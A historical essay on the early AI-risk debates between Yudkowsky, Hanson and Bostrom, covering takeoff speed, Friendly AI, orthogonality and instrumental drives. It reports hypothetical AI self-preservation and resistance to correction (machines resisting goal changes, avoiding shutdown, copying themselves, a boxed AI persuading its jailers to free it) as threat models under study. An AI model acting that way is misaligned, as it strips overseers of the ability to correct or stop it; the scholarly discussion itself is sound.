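# The Early AI Risk Debates between Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom, and How AI Safety Became a Priority for Effective Altruists

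## The people, the forums and the question they argued about

From the mid-1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom argued on mailing lists, on blogs and in academic papers about what would happen if machines became more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky was a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), Hanson an American economist and Bostrom a Swedish philosopher. All three thought that such machines were possible and would transform the world. They disagreed about much else, including whether the change would take days or decades and what people should do beforehand. They also disagreed about whether a single machine, the company or government that built it, or nobody in particular would be in control afterwards.

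For years, few people outside a small online circle followed the argument. It later helped make AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, a priority of the effective altruism movement. The movement formed between about 2009 and 2012 and tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good.

### The ideas they inherited

The argument at the centre of the debate predates the writings of all three participants. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence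 explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Although the prospect alarmed Good, he opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would do so in the twentieth century. The century ended without one. His guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks better, since neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on the brain, have driven most progress in AI since 2012. His argument leaves out how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before, which Hanson and Yudkowsky would later disagree about. If the difficulty grows faster than the machines' ability, the process slows down instead of exploding.

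Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, gave the idea its best-known name. He first published it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later he gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

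Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster than people do would gain a similar advantage over them. Vinge imagined the human era ending within a month or two of the breakthrough, or a day or two, and admitted that he had "only analogies to point to".

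Vinge was equally doubtful that people could control a superhuman machine. He compared it to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" that led the jailers to set him free. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine would also fail, because rules tight enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competitors would then prefer the unrestricted version. The same competition would defeat any legal ban. He considered human extinction one possible result. People could still set the starting conditions, and Vinge recommended more work on combining people with computers, which he thought was an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI alone.

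Vinge also described how his forecast could fail. Some researchers suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would "wake up".

Others had worried about intelligent machines before Good and Vinge. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) begins in 1863 with the English writer Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines would come to rule the world and urged people to destroy them all. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers quickly and, at some stage, to take control. By 1959 Good had described an intelligence explosion and written that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".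 In 1970 he explained that an off switch might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The roboticist Hans Moravec agreed in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but favoured building them anyway because he thought only a fast-growing civilisation could survive plagues, asteroids and other dangers.

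Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, wanted to show that these ideas grew gradually as they passed from person to person. As one reader complained, his list includes only people who contributed to the case for concern. It is good evidence that the worry was old, but it doesn't show how many experts shared it, and many did not. Burden and colleagues (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

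Later writers needed more precise terms than "singularity", which had come to cover several different predictions. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast or "hard" takeoff might last hours or weeks, and a slow or "soft" one might last years or decades. Yudkowsky called a very fast takeoff within a single AI or project "foom". Whole brain emulation is a different route to machine intelligence, in which engineers copy a particular person's brain into a computer simulation detailed enough to think as that person would. The copy is called an "upload", and Hanson later called it an "em". It would start with human motives, which an AI written from scratch might not have.

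### The three participants

Eliezer Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979 to a Modern Orthodox Jewish family. He left school in the eighth grade because of chronic health problems, never attended high school or college, and taught himself. At twenty he co-founded an institute to hasten the creation of superintelligence, a goal he later opposed. He coined the term "Friendly AI" for an AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way, an early name for what researchers now call alignment. He gained a large online readership as much through his essays on clear thinking and a long *Harry Potter* fan fiction as through his work on AI. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing for the claim in its title.

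Robin Hanson, born in 1959, took degrees in physics and the philosophy of science. He then did research at the aerospace company Lockheed and at NASA on AI and on Bayesian statistics, a method of updating beliefs as evidence comes in. He received a doctorate in social science from Caltech in 1997 and became an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Economists know him mainly for his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by emulated brains. Of the three, only he had worked as an AI researcher in established laboratories, and he was the most sceptical that a single machine could suddenly become far more capable than the rest of the world.

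Nick Bostrom, born in Helsingborg in 1973, studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience before completing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2000. His thesis examined how to reason about probability when one's evidence depends on one existing to observe it. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and brought the subject of AI risk to a general audience.

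### The forums

All three men wrote for the Extropians mailing list, an email discussion group for transhumanists who favoured free markets. The list grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that the British philosopher Max More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow started in 1988 with a print run of fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*. More later recalled on the website of the newsletter Roots of Progress that he and another graduate student founded the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, with no money. The British newspaper The Observer (1995) put the group on its cover and reported that More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American company Alcor to have his body frozen after death, and that he expected brain implants before long.

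Members of the extropians mailing list could try out ideas without being laughed at. They included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous. They discussed AI alongside cryonics, Mars, morality and politics. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) covers about 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. With the later addition of the successor list, which is still running, it covers about 256,000 messages.

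Muehlhauser dates the list to 1991, but the surviving public messages in that archive begin in 1996. In the early years only paying members could read the list, and they were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. When a member said in June 1999 that nobody had archived those years, Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria in an email headed *Re: Nextropians*. Max More told him to relax, because he had kept practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992". Publishing the private messages would require the consent of everyone who wrote them, so accounts of who said what first before 1996 still rely partly on memory.

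Yudkowsky started a more specialised mailing list, SL4, in 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had devised to rank ideas about the future by how startling most people would find them. SL4 was for readers who already took superintelligence seriously and wanted to discuss its details without defending the premise.

Overcoming Bias, a group blog that opened in November 2006, had the wider purpose of examining systematic errors in human judgement and how to correct them. Hanson and Yudkowsky were its principal writers and could answer each other's essays within days. In late 2008 they used the blog to debate at length how fast takeoff would be and how many projects would share in it. Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Its opening pages introduce Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI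 and recursive self-improvement" (an AI's improvement of the abilities it uses to make its next improvements). That description is not independent, since his employer published the book.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Any registered reader could publish on LessWrong, which was meant to train its users in better reasoning. Yudkowsky's essays, known as "the Sequences", served as the common textbook. Readers who came for advice on avoiding mistakes, including many future effective altruists, also found his case for fearing superintelligence.

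### The two institutes

Yudkowsky's base was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he co-founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to build advanced AI sooner, but over the next few years it shifted its focus to making AI safe. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley, California. It sold the conference and its own name in December 2012, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* begins with Good's passage from 1965, but the quotation stops just before his condition that the machine be docile.

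Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in November 2005. Its researchers wrote about the same questions in journal articles and edited volumes, and also studied pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They grouped these subjects under the term "existential risk", which Bostrom had defined in a 2002 paper as a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically cutting short humanity's potential. The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Among the institute's researchers was Toby Ord, the founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, after what its staff described as growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy.

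Burden and colleagues see the 2000s as the decade when thinking about AI risk moved from speculation towards more rigorous reasoning, and they treat Yudkowsky and Bostrom as the main figures. The two men's institutes both had close ties to Hanson. Bostrom's sponsored Overcoming Bias and had Hanson as a research associate, while Yudkowsky's published both sides of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their disagreements were real, but the three men were colleagues who read the same books and cited one another, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

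### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1991 | The Extropians mailing list begins |
| 1993 | Vinge presents his paper on the Singularity |
| 1998 | Hanson hosts a written exchange on Vinge's idea |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute and starts SL4 |
| 2002 | Bostrom publishes his definition of existential risk |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens |
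| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff on Overcoming Bias |
| 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong; Ord founds Giving What We Can |
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | Hanson publishes *The Age of Em* |
| 2017 | Yudkowsky and Hanson resume their argument over AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go |

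## What the three wrote in the 1990s, and how Yudkowsky changed his mind

In September 1998 Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all took part in a discussion of Vinge's paper on the Singularity. Their comments survive, along with many of the emails that followed. They were written years before the books and essays the three men became known for. Hanson was already making much the same argument he would make a decade later. Bostrom already held one of the main ideas of *Superintelligence* but saw little danger in it. Yudkowsky, then about nineteen, wanted people to build a superintelligence as fast as possible and trusted it to do what was right.

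### The discussion of Vinge's paper

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson himself, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list. Good, Minsky, Moravec, Drexler and the physicist Freeman Dyson were invited to comment, but none did. Most of those who commented were science-fiction writers or transhumanists, so the comments are a poor guide to what experts thought at the time.

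Hanson agreed that uploads and other new kinds of mind would probably appear within a century. He objected to the idea that smarter machines would produce still smarter ones at an ever faster pace. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer who repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, and assume that the task never gets harder. Each round would then take slightly less time than the one before. If the first round took a week, infinitely many rounds would take only 101 weeks, and intelligence would become infinite. But if each round is also 1% harder than the last, every round takes a week, and intelligence grows at a steady 1% a week without ever becoming infinite. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows.

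Hanson expected improvements to get harder, because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further years of study add less and less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without speeding up, although smarter people might have been expected to find better ways of teaching and thinking. Computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, because the design work had become harder too. Economists had also found no simple link between growth rates and either intelligence or processor speed. Hanson argued that faster calculation makes some goods cheaper once, which raises output once but does not permanently speed up its growth.

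These examples give good reason to expect diminishing returns. But none of them involves a mind that can rewrite its own workings, a point Yudkowsky soon emphasized.

Hanson also disputed Vinge's claim that people could no more understand superhuman minds than goldfish can understand people. He replied that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly. He argued that anyone who can reason in general terms can learn a good deal about a more capable mind, and that groups of people already manage systems that no member fully understands. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the future beyond a certain point.

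Bostrom, then a doctoral student, made the same complaint. He separated three claims that Vinge had run together and called them Verticality (progress becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He doubted the third even if the first two were true. He pointed out that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He thought some things were fairly predictable, such as a wave of space colonisation spreading at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also suspected that there might not be several independent, competing powers, an early sign of his later interest in a world with one decision-making power at the top.

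Bostrom argued that people could predict more because they would choose the values of the first superintelligence. Its advanced technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values, so the future would follow one of a small number of "tracks", each leading to whatever arrangement of matter best satisfied a particular value. He saw no reason for the machine to abandon its values as it grew more intelligent. He thought that anyone who expected it to "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal was assuming that it had a human psychology. A superintelligence might just as well have the sole goal of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible.

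Bostrom later replaced the benches with paperclips and developed the general point into his orthogonality thesis. In 1998, however, he added that it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build such a machine. He mentioned that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values by accident, but said this would require a serious mistake. He did not suggest that such a mistake might be hard to avoid, an idea that is central to his later work.

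Yudkowsky's comment began with a warning that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He did not know whether superintelligences improved their creators or took them apart "for spare atoms", but if he had to choose between humanity and the machines, he would choose the machines. He assumed that moral questions have true answers, and argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at finding those answers and more likely to act on them. He concluded that even someone with no idea what is ultimately good should help to build one. If it did exterminate humanity, he thought, it would have reasons that its victims would accept if they were equally intelligent.

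Yudkowsky was already convinced of the first step of this argument a year earlier. In *Ethics and Morality*, an email to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1997) compared ethics to physics. The laws of nature depend on complex numbers whether or not people find them intuitive, and he thought right and wrong were objective facts in the same way. A person's goals could therefore be mistaken, just as the belief that the Earth is flat is mistaken. He wrote that nobody yet knew which goals were correct, "INCLUDING me!", and he hoped that greater intelligence would find out.

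The last step is weak because a machine could work out what is right and still not care about it, just as a person can know the rules of a game and decline to play. Yudkowsky admitted in his 1998 comment that morality might be a product of evolution with no truth behind it, in which case he could be "suicidally wrong". But he thought that giving an AI fixed goals would be more dangerous. An order to serve humans fails if "humans" can come to mean robots or "serve" can come to mean exterminate. He proposed giving the machine only goals that logic supported. He believed that if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would stop.

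Vinge replied to all three. He still thought superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding, but he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment and distrusted it for that reason. He observed that followers of many successful ideologies have been told that something is both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. He hoped that his own forecast of a very fast transition was wrong, because a slow one would be "ever so much safer". The worst case he described was an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently and each taking bigger risks as the race neared its end.

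Vinge also suggested how to tell whether the Singularity was coming. If programmers kept building software by strict, predictable engineering, he expected it to become too complex for them to manage and the Singularity never to arrive. If the most powerful systems of the next ten or fifteen years were best described in biological terms and behaved less predictably, the Singularity was probably on its way. The rise of neural networks from 2012 came within that period and fits the biological description well.

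### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the mailing list

Hanson (1998) opened the email debate on 7 September with a message headed *Singularity*, in which he tried to clarify the claim about speed. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept almost any transformation over a billion years, while Vinge thought one likely within a few years. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking speed up, and doubted this for two reasons. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years although human brains ran no faster, and it had barely responded to the enormous increase in computer speed over the past century.

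Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to affect growth, and that their influence might appear only above some threshold. Hanson's figures could not rule this out, and he replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its 1990s pace, output would double about every two years. He was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

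Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to come from a "seed AI", a program that might start far below human level and rewrite itself. He saw the history of AI as a few big successes among many failures, so he expected a seed AI to advance in sudden leaps between periods when it was stuck. Hanson proposed a test of this view in a second email headed *Singularity* (1998). If half a dozen big insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. In reality, programmers needed years of reading and experience. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a big success was EURISKO, a program by the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat. But Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from it that researchers had already found most of the big ideas and now had to collect many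 small pieces of knowledge.

They also disagreed about whether history contained anything comparable to a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought it did not, because evolution had improved human brains from outside, while a seed AI would improve itself. Hanson answered that cultures improve themselves by changing what adults teach children. He accepted that human history might include breakthroughs, but said they had raised the rate of growth without causing a sudden jump in the level. For example, the number of Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe, did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. He concluded that history might support faster growth in future, but gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks".

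By mid-September Hanson had decided that Vinge would not defend a specific claim about timing, and he turned to Yudkowsky as the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. On 17 September Hanson asked which past processes Yudkowsky would accept as relevant, and listed the evolution of life, economic growth, learning in people and animals, the growth of cities, scientific progress and several others. If Yudkowsky accepted none, Hanson wanted to know where the theory came from, whether anyone else used it and what evidence could support it.

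"None, of course," Yudkowsky replied the same day. He had written a design for a superhuman AI and did not need analogies. He thought all arguments from analogy were worthless, including those on his own side, because nobody could have predicted the Cro-Magnons by extrapolating from the Neanderthals. He hypothesized that a mind about five times as capable as a human would move very quickly to nanotechnology, building machines molecule by molecule, and from there to billions of times human intelligence. He added that only people with technical knowledge could follow the reasons for believing this.

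The next day Hanson criticised a calculation from one of Yudkowsky's web essays. Yudkowsky had written that computer speeds double every two years. Once computers are as intelligent as their designers and take over the work, the next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point computing power becomes infinite. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time, and that hiring twice as many chip designers would not halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration and that the scenario was not plausible as it stood. His real reason for expecting a Singularity was that he thought he could build the AI himself. With a computer as powerful as the brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project,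 he expected to need less than five years, and he expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

Yudkowsky had a point about analogies, since nothing in Hanson's list had ever redesigned its own brain. But he replaced them with an untested design of his own, which Hanson could not check. Hanson's evidence was indirect, but anyone could examine it. Yudkowsky's design also did not last. Ten years later he wrote that he could say what his 1997 proposals for AI would have done only "insofar as they were coherent enough".

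Yudkowsky saw the difficulty himself, and on 18 September he posted a parody of the King James Bible in which each person sees the Singularity in terms of his own profession. The economist sees a revolution like earlier ones, and the "cognitive engineer" sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. Many of the debaters have an amateur's grasp of the others' fields, but each trusts his own most, and at the end they are still debating.

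### From fast AI to Friendly AI

Over the next two years Yudkowsky tried to put his plan into practice. *LIST* (Yudkowsky 1999) announced his new mailing list for "Singularitarians" who would pool their time, influence and money. The Singularity Institute followed in 2000. He described his early strategy in a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky 2008), he wanted to get "any superintelligence, as fast as possible", by trying every method that looked as if it might work, preferably all at once.

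Yudkowsky had argued that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover it, and if life has none, nothing the superintelligence does can be wrong. His first doubt concerned the second case, which he had dismissed. As *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky 2008) recounts, it occurred to him in 2000 that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life is meaningless. His theory gave him the easy answer that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences is not right either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one, and the conflict could spoil the outcome even if life did have a meaning. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably rather live whether or not life had a meaning. Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretences. He therefore began to work out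 a "fallback morality" that programmers could build into the machine, and for the first time had to think about how anyone would do that in practice.

The institute published the result, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), in June 2001 as a paper nearly as long as a book. Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI by its outward behaviour, not by any particular internal design. He ruled out any method that depended on limiting the AI's intelligence or making it believe something false, because it would fail as the AI improved. He also advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

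Yudkowsky spends much of the paper arguing against imagining an AI as a person. Selfishness and the urge to retaliate are products of human evolution, he wrote, and a designed mind need not have them. An AI therefore need not rebel as machines do in films, but it would not become kind by itself either. Programmers would have to make it kind, and they could not write a rule for every situation. He illustrated this with an imaginary planet whose inhabitants fight over which side of the road to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller would not need to join the quarrel. It would understand that both parties want fewer accidents, find out which side of the road is safer and send the cars there.

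Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to correct its makers' mistakes. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and it would redesign itself if someone later found a better philosophy of Friendliness. A real one should at least respond to what its programmers meant, including their wish that it not depend on them for ever. He also proposed safeguards such as several layers of error detection, ethical prohibitions and a "flight recorder" in the hardware. In the paper's policy section, he opposed government regulation and favoured selective support for safer projects.

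The paper includes an example close to Bostrom's park benches. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the solar system into computer hardware to do it, killing everyone. This did not discourage Yudkowsky. He argued that everyone who hears the story knows at once that the machine has behaved badly, so an AI that fully understood the complicated judgement they are using might avoid the problem. He did not explain why an AI that understood the judgement would also adopt it, which is a smaller version of the gap in his 1998 argument.

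Some people outside his circle were indifferent to the paper. When Wired reported on the project that April, Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the magazine that the enormous challenge was to make a reasonably intelligent system, and that making it friendly would be relatively easy.

### The change of 2002

Yudkowsky had accepted that an AI could be dangerous, but he had not changed his plans much. By his own account in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he gave up an idea for an open-source AI project but still expected to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He thought of Friendly AI as a contingency plan in case life had no meaning, which he considered unlikely. Because he admitted his error a little at a time, he could repair the argument for his strategy after each concession and never had to ask whether the strategy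 was wrong.

He dates the end of this period to late 2002. According to a LessWrong summary of his post on the episode, he recognised his mistakes when he pictured an AI as an "optimization process", something that steers the world towards a particular result. Such a process can be extremely effective at reaching its target even if the target isn't good. He then concluded that his old proposals would have killed everyone.

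In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) summed up the lesson as "Nature was allowed to kill me". He had always known that he could die, but he had felt that the future was indestructible and that all would be well if humanity survived until the Singularity. Now he saw that a project could be more careful than all its rivals and still fail because it was not careful enough, and that good arguments for accepting a risk do not make the risk smaller. He compared his position to facing ground that might contain a landmine, where the only policy that would have saved him was to refuse to step forward until he knew it was safe. He decided to stop trying to build an AI until he understood how to make one safe, although he knew that admitting this would make him lose status among researchers who respected working programs.

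Yudkowsky gave up a narrower premise than "morality is objective". In *That Tiny Note of Discord* he identified the flaw as treating "right" as if it meant "universally compelling argument". An action may really be right even if no argument for it would move every possible mind. He kept his other main beliefs. He still thought that people could build a superintelligence, and that it would improve itself very quickly and be immensely powerful. He also kept the long-term aim of building one, and still doubted that governments could do anything sensible about it. Once he stopped thinking that any superintelligence would be good, the beliefs that had made the project urgent made it deadly.

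Some readers of the 2008 post were not persuaded. One asked how far Yudkowsky's past mistakes had lowered his confidence in his current views. The question was reasonable, because he had been just as sure of himself in 1998, when he refused to defend his belief in a fast takeoff with evidence, and he still held that belief. Another reader called his method "vague to the point of uselessness". Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, made a more practical objection. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and that solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AI. A cautious project was therefore unlikely to finish first. Another reader answered that finishing first is worth nothing unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

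### How far older documents support his account

Yudkowsky's story is a memoir written six years after the main event, and *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky 2008), the post about the turning point, opens its account with the words "Memory fades". He also had a reason to tell the story. He says in the posts that he had in mind the would-be AI builders he kept meeting, who had their own clever reasons for ignoring Friendly AI.

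The older documents that exist mostly support his later account. His emails and comments from 1997 and 1998 confirm that he believed in an objective morality that a superintelligence would discover. *Making HAL Your Pal* (McCullagh 2001), a Wired article from April 2001, independently supports the date of his first doubts. It reported that Yudkowsky had spent the past eight months writing about the problem, so he must have started around August 2000, within weeks of founding the institute. In December 2004 he told the SL4 list that he had once been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, so he did not invent the reversal for his 2008 readers.

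The evidence for the turning point in late 2002 is weaker. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2020), an index of the posts that Yudkowsky and Ruby edited, puts the final change in 2003. Yudkowsky has also told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call". The memoir is also hard to reconcile with *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2008 he recalled that Friendly AI had been only a contingency plan in 2001, but in the paper he wrote that "the future of humanity" was at stake. He may have written with more conviction than he felt, or he may have been too harsh on his younger self when he looked back in 2008.

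Dated texts are even less useful for deciding who persuaded whom. Hanson published Bostrom's comment alongside Yudkowsky's in 1998, so Yudkowsky could have read the objection that a superintelligence would keep whatever values it started with at least two years before he began to doubt his own view. He may have ignored it, or he may have remembered it and used it later. He says he reached the conclusion by working on the technical problem, but he may have forgotten, as people often do, where he first came across the idea.

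## Philosophical arguments that a superintelligence would not share human aims

After 2002 Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence would probably keep the goals it started with, and that those goals might be terrible for people. Over the next twelve years they and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro worked this idea into an argument with five steps:

1. A highly capable AI would act in pursuit of some goal.
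2. Its intelligence would not settle what that goal was.
3. Almost any goal would give it reasons to survive, to protect the goal and to gather resources.
4. Human values are complicated, so its makers could easily give it a goal that left out much of what people care about.
5. If it were powerful enough, they would have no chance to correct the mistake.

The claims about intelligence and about useful means are mainly conceptual, so a philosopher can examine them without studying actual machines. The other three are empirical because they depend on what engineers build, how well they can control its goals and how quickly it gains power.

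### The paperclip maker

Bostrom's six-page paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) set out most of the argument. It warned against thinking of a superintelligence as just another tool, since a superintelligence could make its own plans. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might "resist with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. If a well-meaning team gave it this goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories, even if it hated no one.

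Bostrom had given little weight to such a mistake in 1998, but he now treated it as a serious danger. Even so, he concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from other threats, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

Bostrom expected the machine to keep its goal because an agent that wants paperclips will judge any proposed change by how many paperclips would result, and an agent that stopped wanting them would make fewer. He admitted that this may not apply to people, who have competing desires and often no identifiable top goal. He applied it to machines with an explicit top goal, and recommended that engineers build them that way so that a friendly machine would stay friendly. The first step of the argument was therefore partly a design proposal, which engineers might not follow.

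### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom later named the second step the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) held that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

As a teenager Yudkowsky had believed the opposite, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom's answer drew on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom also gave an argument that did not depend on Hume. Even if there are moral facts, and everyone who fully understands them wants to act on them, a machine could plan brilliantly without being able to understand them. He borrowed an example from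 the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at arranging his life around it.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is logically possible, as he explained in a footnote. It does not establish which goals the first superintelligence is likely to have. He also noted that a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

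In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published by Oxford University Press in 2008, Yudkowsky (2006) tried to explain why people find such a mind hard to imagine. He pictured a map of all possible minds, with humans in one tiny circle. Two AIs on this map might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. He cited a psychology experiment by Barrett and Keil, who gave people stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. The readers still thought of it in strongly human terms, though less so than another group who read the same stories about God. The experiment helps explain why people expect human motives in a machine, but it does not show that machines will lack them. Engineers do not pick minds from the map at random, and an AI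 that learned from human writing might end up nearer the human circle than Yudkowsky's picture suggests.

In 2021 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument relies on two meanings of "intelligence". When its supporters predict that a machine will outwit humanity, they mean an ability that exceeds people's in virtually every field, including ethics. When they claim that it could have any goal, they mean only skill at achieving ends. The natural reply is that a paperclip maker needs only that skill to be dangerous. Bostrom had also granted in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, but he still thought that everything depended on the motives its designers gave it, so a machine could excel at ethics and still pursue paperclips.

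### What almost any goal requires

Omohundro explained why a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips might not stay harmlessly in its factory. At a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, a speaker on military robots suggested that some in the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro began his own talk, published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), by warning that even chess robots could do harm.

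A robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs, and money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors, as Omohundro wrote in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013). It could protect itself by making copies of itself in different places. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro had argued that nearly all such systems would also protect their goals from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the point about the off switch, while people at some of his lectures had stood up "red in the face" to dispute it.

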